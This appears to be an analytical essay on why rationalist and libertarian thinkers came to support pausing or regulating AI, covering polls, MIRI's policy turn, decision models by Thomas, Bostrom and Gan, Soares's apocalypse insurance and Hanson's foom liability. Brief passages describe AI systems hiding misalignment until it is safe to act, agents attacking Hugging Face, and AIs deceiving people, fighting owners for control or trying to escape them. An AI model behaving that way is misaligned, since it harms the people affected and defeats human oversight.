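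Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky signed this one, as did Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Alexander noted that a former American assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes also signed. The statement didn't commit signatories to any particular law, which partly explains why both AI executives and their critics could sign it.

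Some people in effective altruism objected to the change. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose argued that a global pause was highly unlikely and that supporters of a temporary pause had no right to assume it would lead to a global one. *Risk of AI deceleration*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the older transhumanist argument that technological progress had reduced suffering more than anything else in history.

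### What the public told pollsters

Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that campaigns to win over a majority can take decades. Grace thought people were easier to convince than her colleagues assumed, though her evidence was mostly anecdotal. She had discussed AI risk with taxi drivers and her therapist, and a make-up artist had given her a long rant about the dangers of AI. She suspected that the most stubborn sceptics were intellectuals who argued with AI-risk people online.

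Polls soon gave Grace's view better support. In April 2023, YouGov found that 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. That spring, Rethink Priorities found 51% of Americans in favour of a pause and 25% against. The gap between the two results suggests that answers depend heavily on the wording of the question, especially when people have only just heard of the subject. Still, more people supported a pause than opposed it in both polls. Grace had already noticed that Americans didn't consider AI their most pressing problem, and politicians respond less to opinions that don't decide votes.

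The movement was slow to use this support. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* attributes this to the movement's insularity. For years, people in the field preferred closed-door meetings and long blog posts to the mass media, believing that a small group of very clever people could save the world without anyone's permission.

### MIRI's move to policy and communications

In January 2024 MIRI announced that its priorities were now policy first, communications second and research third. It sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood the subject far better. Its 2013 mission statement had put research and public awareness first.

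MIRI's researchers then studied technical means of halting AI progress, such as tracking where chips are. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, recommended their paper as a dispassionate account of what a halt would require, but noted that MIRI's conclusions were controversial.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argued that any company using present methods to build a superintelligence would kill everyone, and called for an enforced international ban, although Soares regards government action as a last resort. The LessWrong post *Google Strengthens Its Safety Framework* records that the book reached seventh place on the New York Times list of print and electronic non-fiction, though sales don't measure how many readers it persuaded. MIRI had spent most of its history writing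 for a few thousand specialists, so the book gave it a much larger audience.

### Ben Landau-Taylor's criticism of the strategy

In an essay for Palladium magazine, Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer who had spent years around the rationalist community, argued that its members had helped to start the AI race they feared. Peter Thiel was DeepMind's first investor, and Jaan Tallinn, the rationalists' most important donor, also invested early. Landau-Taylor argued that the only policy most rationalists agreed on was to slow AI "somehow" to buy time.

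He also predicted that lobbying would backfire. If campaigners convinced the American government that AI would decide humanity's future and was too dangerous for private companies, he wrote, the government would "drive research and development for military purposes", as it had with other powerful technologies over the past century. He saw no good argument for any estimate of when AGI might be built, and he preferred to work on raising human intelligence.

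One reader of the essay replied that campaigners wanted time for alignment research, which accumulates steadily, more than for better institutions. Another doubted that alignment could be solved even with a hundred years of work. A third said that most policy organisations wanted transparency, safety research and preparation for international agreements, and that Landau-Taylor had misdescribed them. Several thought that uncertainty about when AGI would arrive did not justify doing nothing, since a government could sensibly prepare for an asteroid without knowing when it would hit.

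The warning about the military is harder to answer. One reader estimated that the world spent about $0.1 billion a year on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, so a government that cared about both could multiply safety spending much more easily. That is true, but a small percentage increase in spending on capabilities could still exceed the whole safety budget. Another reader said the same fear had kept the community away from government until two or three years earlier. A third wished people had not believed the warning ten years before, because they might have tried something better.

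A government can regulate companies and build military AI at the same time, so both sides could be partly right. Landau-Taylor's objection is strongest against lobbying that only persuades officials that AI is powerful. It is weaker against proposals for a mutual limit, which would also apply to military projects.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Alexander's 2022 essay mentioned the hope that friendly companies would slow down voluntarily. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened that hope by dropping its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic had adopted the arms-race argument that Grace had tried to answer.

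In March 2026 a group called StopTheRace.ai planned a protest outside several AI companies' offices, asking each to stop AI research if every other company in the world did the same. Alexander reported that Hassabis had informally agreed to something like this, and that Anthropic had shown interest without making an explicit commitment. He called the request "a reasonable ask" but thought it so unlikely to succeed that the protest would mainly raise awareness. He later introduced "Plan A", a slowdown proposal from the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario. One reader on Astral Codex Ten called the plan a wish-list that assumed the United States would make only good decisions.

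The signatories of the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" included staff at Google and OpenAI and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. In the statement, which Clark reprinted, they wrote that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that industry and governments might therefore need a way to buy time, but that every company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. This is close to the situation in Grace's table, where each side wants to refrain only if the other does.

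On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic promised to adopt the evaluators whatever its competitors did. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and made the same promise about evaluators, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Amodei had known the argument since at least 2013, when he attended MIRI's strategy discussion, years before he ran a company that helped create the AI race.

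Hassabis proposed a standards body to which companies would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. In the responses collected in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, Eli Tyre asked whether a company could escape review by never releasing a model and using it only to build stronger ones. Connor Leahy, an AI-safety campaigner, objected to giving industry regulatory power and wanted governments to ban superintelligence. The LessWrong post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* took a middle position, arguing that after well-publicised alignment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, slowing progress until scientists understood the strongest existing systems would be more sensible.

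Few of these people are clear examples of the AI exception. Outside evaluators and voluntary reviews are not strong state limits, and most of the signatories have not published any general opposition to regulation. An executive might also support industry-wide limits so that his company would not have to slow down alone. The 2026 statements are part of a wider shift in which the industry has accepted that competition makes caution difficult. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are much better examples of the exception, because both have explained at length why they distrust most regulation.

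### Converts and newcomers

Yudkowsky's change is the best documented. Alexander, who had never firmly opposed a slowdown, first described the objections to it and later helped present a plan for one. Grace wrote that people seemed to move towards her view when she argued with them in person, but she didn't claim to have measured this. In a later discussion among effective altruists, one participant remembered that arguments for beating China had been much more common before ChatGPT, while another remembered no such consensus.

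These people mostly changed their minds about what was feasible. They lost confidence in technical work and in the companies, and became somewhat more hopeful about politics. They could still think poorly of most regulators, and could support an AI treaty without reconsidering their views on drug approval or housing rules.

The change was not universal. Bostrom had helped transhumanists put technological extinction on their agenda in 1998, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only people already alive, he found that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, because everyone now living will otherwise die of something else.

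Newcomers probably account for more of the growth than converts do. Hinton, Bengio, former defence officials, company employees and the majorities in opinion polls did not come to the issue through the Extropians or the economics blogs, and their support for AI limits does not depend on having been libertarian first. RobertM estimated in 2023 that libertarians were a minority of the advocates. The libertarian share of LessWrong survey respondents has fallen only slightly since 2012, so there is little sign that the old community gave up its politics. Measuring conversion properly would require asking the same people about both AI and regulation in general before and after 2022, and nobody appears to have done so.

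## The argument that AI is different from other regulated technologies

People can hold the AI exception without thinking any better of governments than they did before. RobertM's 2023 post explains how, using reasoning that RobertM called generally pretty obvious. The argument has five steps:

1. Regulation usually slows a technology down, because it makes research and business more expensive.
2. That is usually bad, since new technology tends to make people richer and healthier.
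3. AI companies are on course to build a superintelligence that kills everyone, perhaps within a decade or a few.
4. Slowing them down would give researchers more time to solve alignment.
5. The effect that normally counts against regulation therefore counts in favour of regulating AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the argument more bluntly in the comments on Maxwell Tabarrok's LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024). He agreed that regulation often goes wrong, but wrote that "we have to try, because worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed."

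This argument doesn't require wise officials. RobertM wrote that the government is not a malicious genie that does the opposite of whatever people ask. Its interventions go wrong in familiar ways, and delay is one of the most common. RobertM wrote of libertarians who reason this way that "to a first approximation, all they care about is buying time". They don't expect mandatory safety tests to catch a misaligned superintelligence, or a government to work out what an AI should value.

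RobertM therefore thought that telling these libertarians that governments make worse whatever they get involved in did not answer their argument. A relevant objection would show that a particular law would leave researchers less time than having no law, or would make alignment harder. The argument does not support a law that adds paperwork without delaying the most powerful systems.

### Mistakes that nobody survives

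Libertarians usually prefer to let people try a risky product and learn from the results. After an accident, customers leave the firm, victims sue it, insurers raise its premiums and competitors copy safer designs. A bad drug or a badly built reactor can kill many people, but the survivors can correct the mistake. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence killed everyone, no one would be left to correct it.

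The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) applies the same reasoning to regulators. It proposes that outside assessors estimate each company's risk in advance, because checks made afterwards are useless when a single failure is irreversible. Its example limit is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. The US aviation regulator, by comparison, allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and engineers could work towards that standard by studying crashes.

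Trial and error might still work if AI systems always failed in small ways first. In a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why companies couldn't keep learning from incidents like the one earlier that month, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He answered, much as Yudkowsky does, that a misaligned AI might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to. So the worst failure might come without warning, though smaller failures could still come first, and developers could learn from those.

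Tabarrok defended companies on different grounds. When a commenter asked why anyone should trust firms that care only about the next quarter's profit, he gave the example of a farmer about to retire. The farmer could exhaust the soil in the last season, but that would lower the farm's price, because buyers pay for future harvests. A politician about to leave office has nothing similar to lose.

Share prices could restrain an AI company in the same way, but only weakly. Its shareholders would bear a tiny part of the loss from human extinction, and the rest would be an externality. An investor who correctly predicted extinction could not collect any winnings, so prices would reflect that risk poorly. Tabarrok accepted that firms' incentives are misaligned in important ways, but asked whether governments could be relied on to improve them.

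### Drake Thomas's counterexample

Someone can believe that AI will probably kill everyone and that regulation would slow it down, yet still have good reason to oppose regulation. RobertM's post includes an example from Drake Thomas that compares what a hypothetical person expects with and without government intervention.

| | No intervention | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Years until superintelligence | 10 | 20 |
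| Misaligned AI destroys humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Somebody aligns the AI, and a dictatorship follows | 0% | 15% |
| Somebody aligns the AI, and the outcome is good | 10% | 5% |

Suppose someone thinks intervention would double the chance that somebody solves alignment, from 10% to 20%, but that three-quarters of those successes would end in an authoritarian dystopia. That leaves a 5% chance of a good outcome, so they should oppose the intervention even though it makes extinction less likely.

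Let p be the chance of a good outcome without intervention, q the chance that somebody solves alignment if there is intervention, and d the chance that dictatorship follows if alignment is solved that way. Intervention is worthwhile if q(1 − d) is greater than p. The break-even value of d is 1 − p/q, which in Thomas's example is 1 − 0.10/0.20, or 50%. Someone who put the risk of dictatorship at 40% would support the intervention, because it would raise the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 12%.

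Someone more pessimistic about alignment may accept a government that Thomas's character would reject. Suppose p is 2%, q is 10% and d is still 75%. Intervention then gives a 2.5% chance of a good outcome, slightly better than 2%, and it stays worthwhile until d reaches 80%. The pessimist thinks just as badly of governments and expects intervention to raise the chance of alignment by 8 percentage points instead of 10, but this multiplies the chance by five, while the increase Thomas's character expects only doubles it. Someone who expects a good outcome with 90% probability without intervention should reject any intervention that carries more than a 10% risk of dictatorship, even if it made alignment certain.

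The rule treats dictatorship as exactly as bad as extinction. If Thomas's character thought life under the dictatorship would be worth at least a third as much as the good outcome, they should support the intervention. A much smaller change would reverse the pessimist's decision. If dictatorship were worse than extinction by about a fifteenth of the value of the good outcome, the pessimist should refuse. Some people do think it is worse, such as Rudi C, a commenter on Tabarrok's post, who wrote that extinction would be preferable to "a totalitarian stagnant state".

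The example also assumes that no dictatorship can arise if governments stay out. If half of the successes without intervention left a company's chief executive ruling the world, p would fall to 5% and Thomas's character would be indifferent. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, replied to Rudi C that AGI itself makes totalitarianism more likely, and that he supports a pause partly for that reason.

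In the same discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo quoted a warning from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant that people who believe everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up. If they are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do. Most of the hope therefore lies in their being wrong, and in that case drastic action could ruin a future that would have gone well.

This objection is powerful when applied to the pessimist's figures. Suppose the pessimist allows a 5% chance that the optimists are right, and that on the optimists' view the chance of a good outcome is 80% without intervention and 21% with it. The overall chance is then 5.9% without intervention and 3.4% with it, so the pessimist should oppose intervention. The 2% can justify the bargain only if it is a final estimate that already allows for being wrong. Kokotajlo replied that Ngo's reasoning would also count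 against operating on a patient who is likely to die without surgery. This is a fair reply if the doctor's prognosis is reliable, but people disagree widely about the prognosis for AI.

### Why libertarian advocates are unusually pessimistic

A commenter attributed the pessimism that RobertM noticed among libertarian advocates to Berkson's bias, since only a severe fear of AI outweighs their dislike of regulation. Thomas's example shows how large the effect might be. Suppose everyone agrees that intervention would raise the chance of solving alignment by 8 percentage points. Someone who sees a 20% risk that it would lead to dictatorship should support it if they think the chance of a good outcome without it is below 32%. Someone who puts that risk at 75% should support it only if the chance is below about 2.7%, so a campaigner who distrusts governments that much must be extremely pessimistic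 about AI.

Libertarians' pessimism is therefore not evidence that they have spotted a danger others have missed. The same figures suggest that their support for regulation could be fragile. If new research persuaded the libertarian in this example that the chance of a good outcome was 3% instead of 2%, they should stop campaigning for the law, while the more trusting advocate could become far more hopeful and still support it.

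Some people who ask for regulation may not be worried. Another commenter on RobertM's post suggested that an AI company might call for regulation in general to seem more credible when opposing a particular bill.

### What an early pause would achieve

RobertM's argument depends on researchers making good use of the extra time. In a comment on the post, Matthew Barnett said he thought the amount and quality of research mattered more than the number of years. He would rather have 10 million researchers work on alignment for 30 years than ten researchers work on it for 3,000 years. The first option provides 10,000 times as many researcher-years.

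Barnett therefore expected early delays to achieve almost nothing. If the world had stopped making computer chips for a year in 2003, he argued, alignment research would hardly have advanced and everything else would have happened a year later. He thought the same was probably true of 2013 and even 2018, though he expected to become more optimistic about delay in the future.

Barnett particularly disliked the March 2023 open letter's proposal to pause the training of giant models. He thought researchers would lose the chance to test their ideas on more capable systems. Companies would also keep investing and improving their algorithms during the pause, so they could start enormous training runs as soon as it ended, and progress might jump. People in AI policy call this build-up an overhang. Barnett preferred to delay the release of models by requiring safety evaluations.

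A model in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, can be used to estimate how much of a pause an overhang might undo. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. He models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, which he takes to last 18 months at full speed. On those assumptions, if companies paused for a year while adding chips, then resumed at full speed, they would complete the 18 months of work in about 11, so the pause would delay the result by only about five months.

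Gan would solve this by making the company return to its original pace after the pause. The company would then have four times as much computing power, so it could keep to that pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers.

Kokotajlo has a harsher solution in case an international agreement collapses. He told Rodriguez that countries might resume the AI race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before, so he wants them to destroy any data centres built after the deal. Destroying them would be a drastic measure for libertarians who started from property rights.

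Governments could also wait to act until AI is more dangerous. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that works on innovation policy, suggests setting thresholds for the automation of AI research. If a company crossed one, governments would encourage it to move resources from risky research into safety work or new applications. This would avoid an unnecessary pause, but regulators would have to recognise in time that a company had reached a threshold.

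The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing would be worthwhile once AI fully automates coding, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some members think starting now would also be clearly worthwhile, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. An early start would set a precedent and let officials practise. A government that waits may change its mind, or may not agree that AI has reached the milestone until AI has passed more dangerous ones. However, Bostrom mentions that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help.

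### Comparing a pause with the deaths it would allow

In the discussion under Tabarrok's post, Barnett proposed the 0.7% benchmark for a one-year pause. That is the share of the world's population that dies each year. He thought a pause might cut the risk of extinction by more than that, but doubted most explanations of how it would help.

Kokotajlo accepted Barnett's benchmark for people who care mainly about those alive today. He guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points, about 14 times what the benchmark requires. He thought the pause would be worthwhile even for an elderly relative with cancer. A relative with an 8% chance of dying during that year, for example, would still be better off with a ten-point improvement.

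Barnett answered that his p(doom) was not much higher than 10%, so he found it hard to see how any policy could lower it by ten percentage points. Another commenter pointed out that the relevant figure is the risk if somebody builds AGI, which is higher than the overall risk if there is a chance that nobody will build it. The two men agreed about the test but disagreed about how great the danger is, which is also what the optimist and the pessimist disagree about in Thomas's example.

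Bostrom's 2026 paper develops this comparison much further. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In his simplest model, the only choice is to launch immediately or never. If x is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below 97% is acceptable. This limit is so high because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large, and it would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years.

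A less crude model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom derives the best waiting time as (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]. Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). His formula gives these waiting times, in years:

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
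|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 18.0 | 9.4 | 4.6 |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly. But at a 20% risk, waiting isn't worthwhile at all if research reduces the risk very slowly. Binder (2021) used a similar method in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

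Bostrom uses a yearly death rate of 2.5%, more than three times Barnett's, because he spreads the deaths of everyone alive today over the next 40 years. Barnett's rate suits a short pause, when the lives lost are those of people who would die during it, while Bostrom's suits a pause long enough for today's population to grow old. If research reduces the risk by 20% a year, some delay is justified when the risk is above about 10% using Bostrom's rate, or above about 3% using Barnett's.

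Medical breakthroughs made without AGI would also reduce the harm of delaying it. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, postponing AGI for 50 years might make sense. One reader objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is.

Like Barnett's benchmark, Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom said on LessWrong that he would not argue that this narrow viewpoint is the correct one, only that it might be part of a more complex view. A critic there expected people to quote the paper as a general case for speeding up AI. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström read it as accelerationism, which he called abhorrent in the present circumstances. Accelerationism fits Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly, but not his advice to be ready to pause once it exists.

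### The value of a pause close to AGI

Bostrom's more detailed model assumes that safety research speeds up greatly once AGI exists, because researchers can study the dangerous system itself and use it to help them. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a gradual slowdown. In the model, the best policy is usually to pause for between a few months and a few years once AGI exists, and sometimes to hurry to reach AGI. This supports Barnett's doubts about early pauses and Kokotajlo's hopes for a late one, but only because Bostrom assumed the speed-up.

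Gan's baseline instead supports an earlier pause. It assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every stage, and that what researchers learn early protects every later model. Under these assumptions, earlier months of research are worth more, and a late pause cannot undo risks that companies have already taken. Which account is right depends on how well lessons from today's AI systems apply to much stronger ones.

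A single company could pause without any law by using up its lead over competitors. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, which should also appeal to libertarians. But he says current leads are only a few months.

A country might have longer. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also finds that a leader pausing alone has about 12 months before a rival overtakes it, but its model assumes a catch-up time of 12 months, so this is not independent evidence. In the AI Futures Project's example, using this time carefully cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. That 35-point fall is 50 times Barnett's benchmark, but the numbers in the example are illustrative.

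Gan examined whether governments could limit both the danger and the delay. In his scenario, the danger from the final model is 57 times the permitted level of roughly 1% a month. Safety research would have to halve that danger almost six times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if companies devote all their computing power to safety. If the rules allow a delay of at most one year, companies can meet the safety limit only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan's baseline assumes. One policy that he can guarantee would meet both limits reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

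Those results depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk, which Gan used to set up his scenario. He stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and RobertM's argument depends on the same unknown. If the research is productive, a short delay could be well worth it even for someone only moderately worried about AI.

Kokotajlo has become less confident in short delays. In 2024 he guessed that a one-year pause near AGI would bring about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. In 2026 he told Rodriguez that a few months would probably not be enough, because developers might need to stop several times and restart some training runs. He thought even a decade would probably be too short if humans did all the research, though trustworthy AIs might finish it in a few years.

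Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, now recommends a long delay. *AI 2040: Plan A* imagines the United States and China postponing superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also make AI companies more transparent and spread power among more companies and countries. The group shares the libertarian enthusiasm for growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers", Kokotajlo told Semafor, adding that people must avoid the risks if they want the benefits. Even with the delay, the economy in the scenario grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s.

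The group behind the plan puts the chance of governments adopting something like it at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. That is 60 points lower than the 75% risk at full speed in the group's example. Over ten years, about 7% of people now alive would die at Barnett's rate and about 22% at Bostrom's, though the plan's own medical advances might reduce both figures. Someone who accepts the group's estimate should therefore support the delay at either death rate. For someone who puts the risk at full speed at about 10%, as Barnett does, the delay could reduce it by at most 10 points, which is slightly more than the share of people who would die at his rate and much less than the share at Bostrom's.

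### When research may not be enough

Extreme pessimism can also weaken the case for delay. If someone thinks alignment is so difficult that intervention would raise the chance of solving it only from 2% to 2.2%, the break-even risk of dictatorship is 9%, compared with 80% for the pessimist who expected a rise to 10%. A reader of Overcoming Bias made the related argument that slowing down helps only if people know what problem they are trying to solve.

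RobertM describes Yudkowsky's proposed moratorium as a way to run a crash programme to raise human intelligence, so that cleverer people can solve alignment. A commenter under the LessWrong post *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* doubted that a century of alignment work would be enough, and had also come to see making people more intelligent as much more important.

Such a programme could take decades. Over 30 years, nearly a fifth of the people now alive would die even at Barnett's rate, and more would die in practice because they would be ageing. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill almost everyone, or who gives great weight to future generations, would accept those deaths. A person who shares Barnett's estimate of the danger and cares mainly about people alive today would find the number far too high.

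## The argument that libertarian principles already permit limits on AI

Some people in the community deny that they make any exception for AI. They argue on deontological grounds that AI companies are endangering people who never agreed to the risk, whereas RobertM relies on the benefits of delay. Nate Soares of MIRI, writing on LessWrong as So8res, made the best-known version of the deontological argument in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023).

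### Risk as a kind of theft

Soares gives the example of a factory whose lead dust threatens a neighbour's child. A common libertarian answer is to make the owner pay for the damage. If the bill is large enough, the owner will use another metal or contain the dust.

This stops working when the damage is greater than the owner's wealth. Limited liability means that a company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested, which Soares calls a subsidy for risk. Suppose a company worth $1 billion can take a gamble with a 90% chance of earning another $1 billion and a 10% chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The gamble costs society $4.1 billion on average, but the shareholders gain $0.8 billion on average because they can lose only the company. An essay in Noema points out that once the damage is enough to bankrupt the company, the company has no financial reason to avoid causing more.

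Liability insurance can solve this problem for ordinary accidents. In Soares's example, a hundred people each have a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times what they own. If each puts a tenth of their wealth into a pool, the pool will cover the one accident they should expect. Soares calls taking large risks with others' lives, without the money or insurance to cover the damage, "theft with extra steps", and he thinks society should treat people who do it much as it treats thieves.

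Insurance of this kind has the same gap as liability. An insurer could sell cover against extinction very cheaply because it would never have to pay out. Soares therefore wants AI developers to pay everyone whose life they endanger, and to pay before they take the risk. He calls this apocalypse insurance. One reader replied that a payment in advance isn't insurance, which is true, since the developer would be buying permission to take the risk.

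### What developers would owe

Soares did not propose a price, but a rough one is easy to calculate. American officials value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Jones (2025) calculated in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that, at this value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. Paying that amount to 8 billion people would cost $800 trillion. The world will produce about $126 trillion this year, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026).

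Jones's $10 million may be too high for this purpose, since most people live in countries where officials use much lower values. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, also questioned whether societies value extinction as the sum of all the individual deaths. She estimated that about $3 billion of American spending on asteroid defence had cut the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 12 in a million, equivalent to saving about 4,000 American lives at roughly $0.75 million each. But she also suggested that the public may misjudge very small probabilities, in which case the low figure reflects a mistake and not what people think their lives are worth.

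The table shows the bill for several combinations of risk and value. A reader of Soares's post took the 0.38% figure from an estimate of the risk of an AI apocalypse before 2100, made by superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

| Risk of extinction | Value of a life | Payment per person | Total | Years of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $100,000 | $800 trillion | 6.3 |
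| 0.38% | $10 million | $38,000 | $304 trillion | 2.4 |
| 1% | $1 million | $10,000 | $80 trillion | 0.6 |
| 0.01% | $1 million | $100 | $0.8 trillion | 0.006 |

No company could pay the first three of these bills. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, gives one of the highest valuations that investors have put on an AI company. If OpenAI paid out its entire value, each person on Earth would get about $156. This would cover an extinction risk of about 1 in 64,000 if a life is worth $10 million, or 1 in 6,400 if it is worth $1 million. If the risk is greater, a law that requires payment would stop OpenAI as completely as a ban, but it would let the company start again once it found a method whose risk it could afford to pay for.

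These prices also leave out everyone who has not been born yet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop a particle collider that some people feared would destroy the Earth, values a year of one person's life at $129,000. For a population of six billion, each year of human history that extinction prevented would add $774 trillion to the loss.

Companies might avoid these bills if they could pay with promises. Soares would let them borrow against the wealth that their AI might create, though he thought this raised difficult questions. A reader imagined OpenAI promising humanity 90% of the universe, then raising its offer to 91% instead of paying any money. On paper this could be worth far more than $800 trillion, but the company would still be endangering everyone. Soares suggested counting only the value beyond what a slightly later, safer developer would have created,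 which would close much of the loophole. He added that he was not presenting a finished policy. Apocalypse insurance works as a ban only if companies must pay in money or property that people can use now.

### Why Soares turns to governments

Soares would prefer a scheme that does not use force, in which people sign a basic agreement not to steal and to cover their liabilities, and refuse to trade with anyone who breaks it. Refusal to trade could be a severe penalty for an AI company, which needs other people's chips and electricity. One reader asked who would punish researchers who ignored the agreement, and how this enforcer would differ from a state. A boycott could take the place of an enforcer only if nearly every supplier joined it, and each supplier could make a great deal of money by leaving.

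Soares doesn't think people can organise such a scheme. But states already exist and have made agreements about nuclear weapons, so he calls for a worldwide shutdown of AI development, enforced by states, until people understand what they are building or have made themselves capable of doing it properly. He does not expect this to work. He says he spent years on technical research partly because he thought government intervention would fail, and turned to governments as a last resort when the research made little progress.

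Another reader thought this step could not solve the problem because voters would have to learn about AI, agree on a policy and elect people to carry it out. Each voter has as little reason to make that effort as each member of a private boycott. The objection is reasonable but too strong, since it also implies that democracies never control pollution or sign arms treaties.

Whether the appeal to governments brings back the exception that Soares denies depends on what a libertarian already allows the state to do. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought the only legitimate state was a minimal one, which protects people's rights to life, liberty, property and contract, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*. Someone who agrees with Nozick can want the police to stop a company from risking people's lives, just as they stop burglars, without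 making an exception.

The economist Murray Rothbard, who wanted no state at all, told Nozick that even a minimal state violates rights. Mack describes the dispute in an essay for Libertarianism.org. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's answer fails at every step. A libertarian who agrees with Rothbard does make an exception to their principles by asking a government to stop AI, but asking it to stop a burglar requires the same exception.

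The shutdown is harder to reconcile with Soares's principle than the use of the state is. Suppose a company paid everyone on Earth to accept a 5% risk of extinction, and everyone agreed. Apocalypse insurance would let the company go ahead, but a shutdown that lasts until people understand AI would not. No company will get everyone's consent, so the two policies would have the same effect on every existing company that poses a substantial risk. They would differ for a developer who could show that its risk was tiny, and a libertarian who accepts the shutdown as a crude substitute for insurance should want to let that developer continue. The same libertarian should also support stopping any other industry that imposes risks this large without paying for them.

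### Hanson's foom liability

Robin Hanson, who is less worried about AI than Soares, proposed a way to require insurance without a ban. "Foom" is the rationalists' word for an intelligence explosion too fast for anyone to stop. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson assumes that for every such disaster there will be many near misses, such as an AI trying and failing to escape its owners' control. If companies have to pay heavily for the harm done in near misses, they will take precautions against them, which should also help prevent the worst case.

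Courts usually make drivers pay for an accident only if they were careless. People who use dynamite or keep tigers have to pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were, because it is hard for a court to say how much care is enough. This is strict liability, and Hanson would apply it to AI. He would also add punitive damages, using the formula D = (M + H) × F^N. D is what the company owes and H is the harm to the victims. M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose, with M above 0 and F above 1. N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm:

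- the AI was improving itself;
- it was acting as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owners monitored it negligently;
- its values had changed greatly;
- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole property from other people.

Suppose lawmakers set M at $1 million and F at 3, and an AI causes $10 million of harm. The company owes $99 million if two of the signs contributed and about $8 billion if six did. Companies would have to carry insurance to prove that they could pay. A separate post from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, explains why insurers might then act as private regulators. Insurers save money when their customers have fewer accidents, so they have a reason to demand precautions, much as car insurers monitor how people drive.

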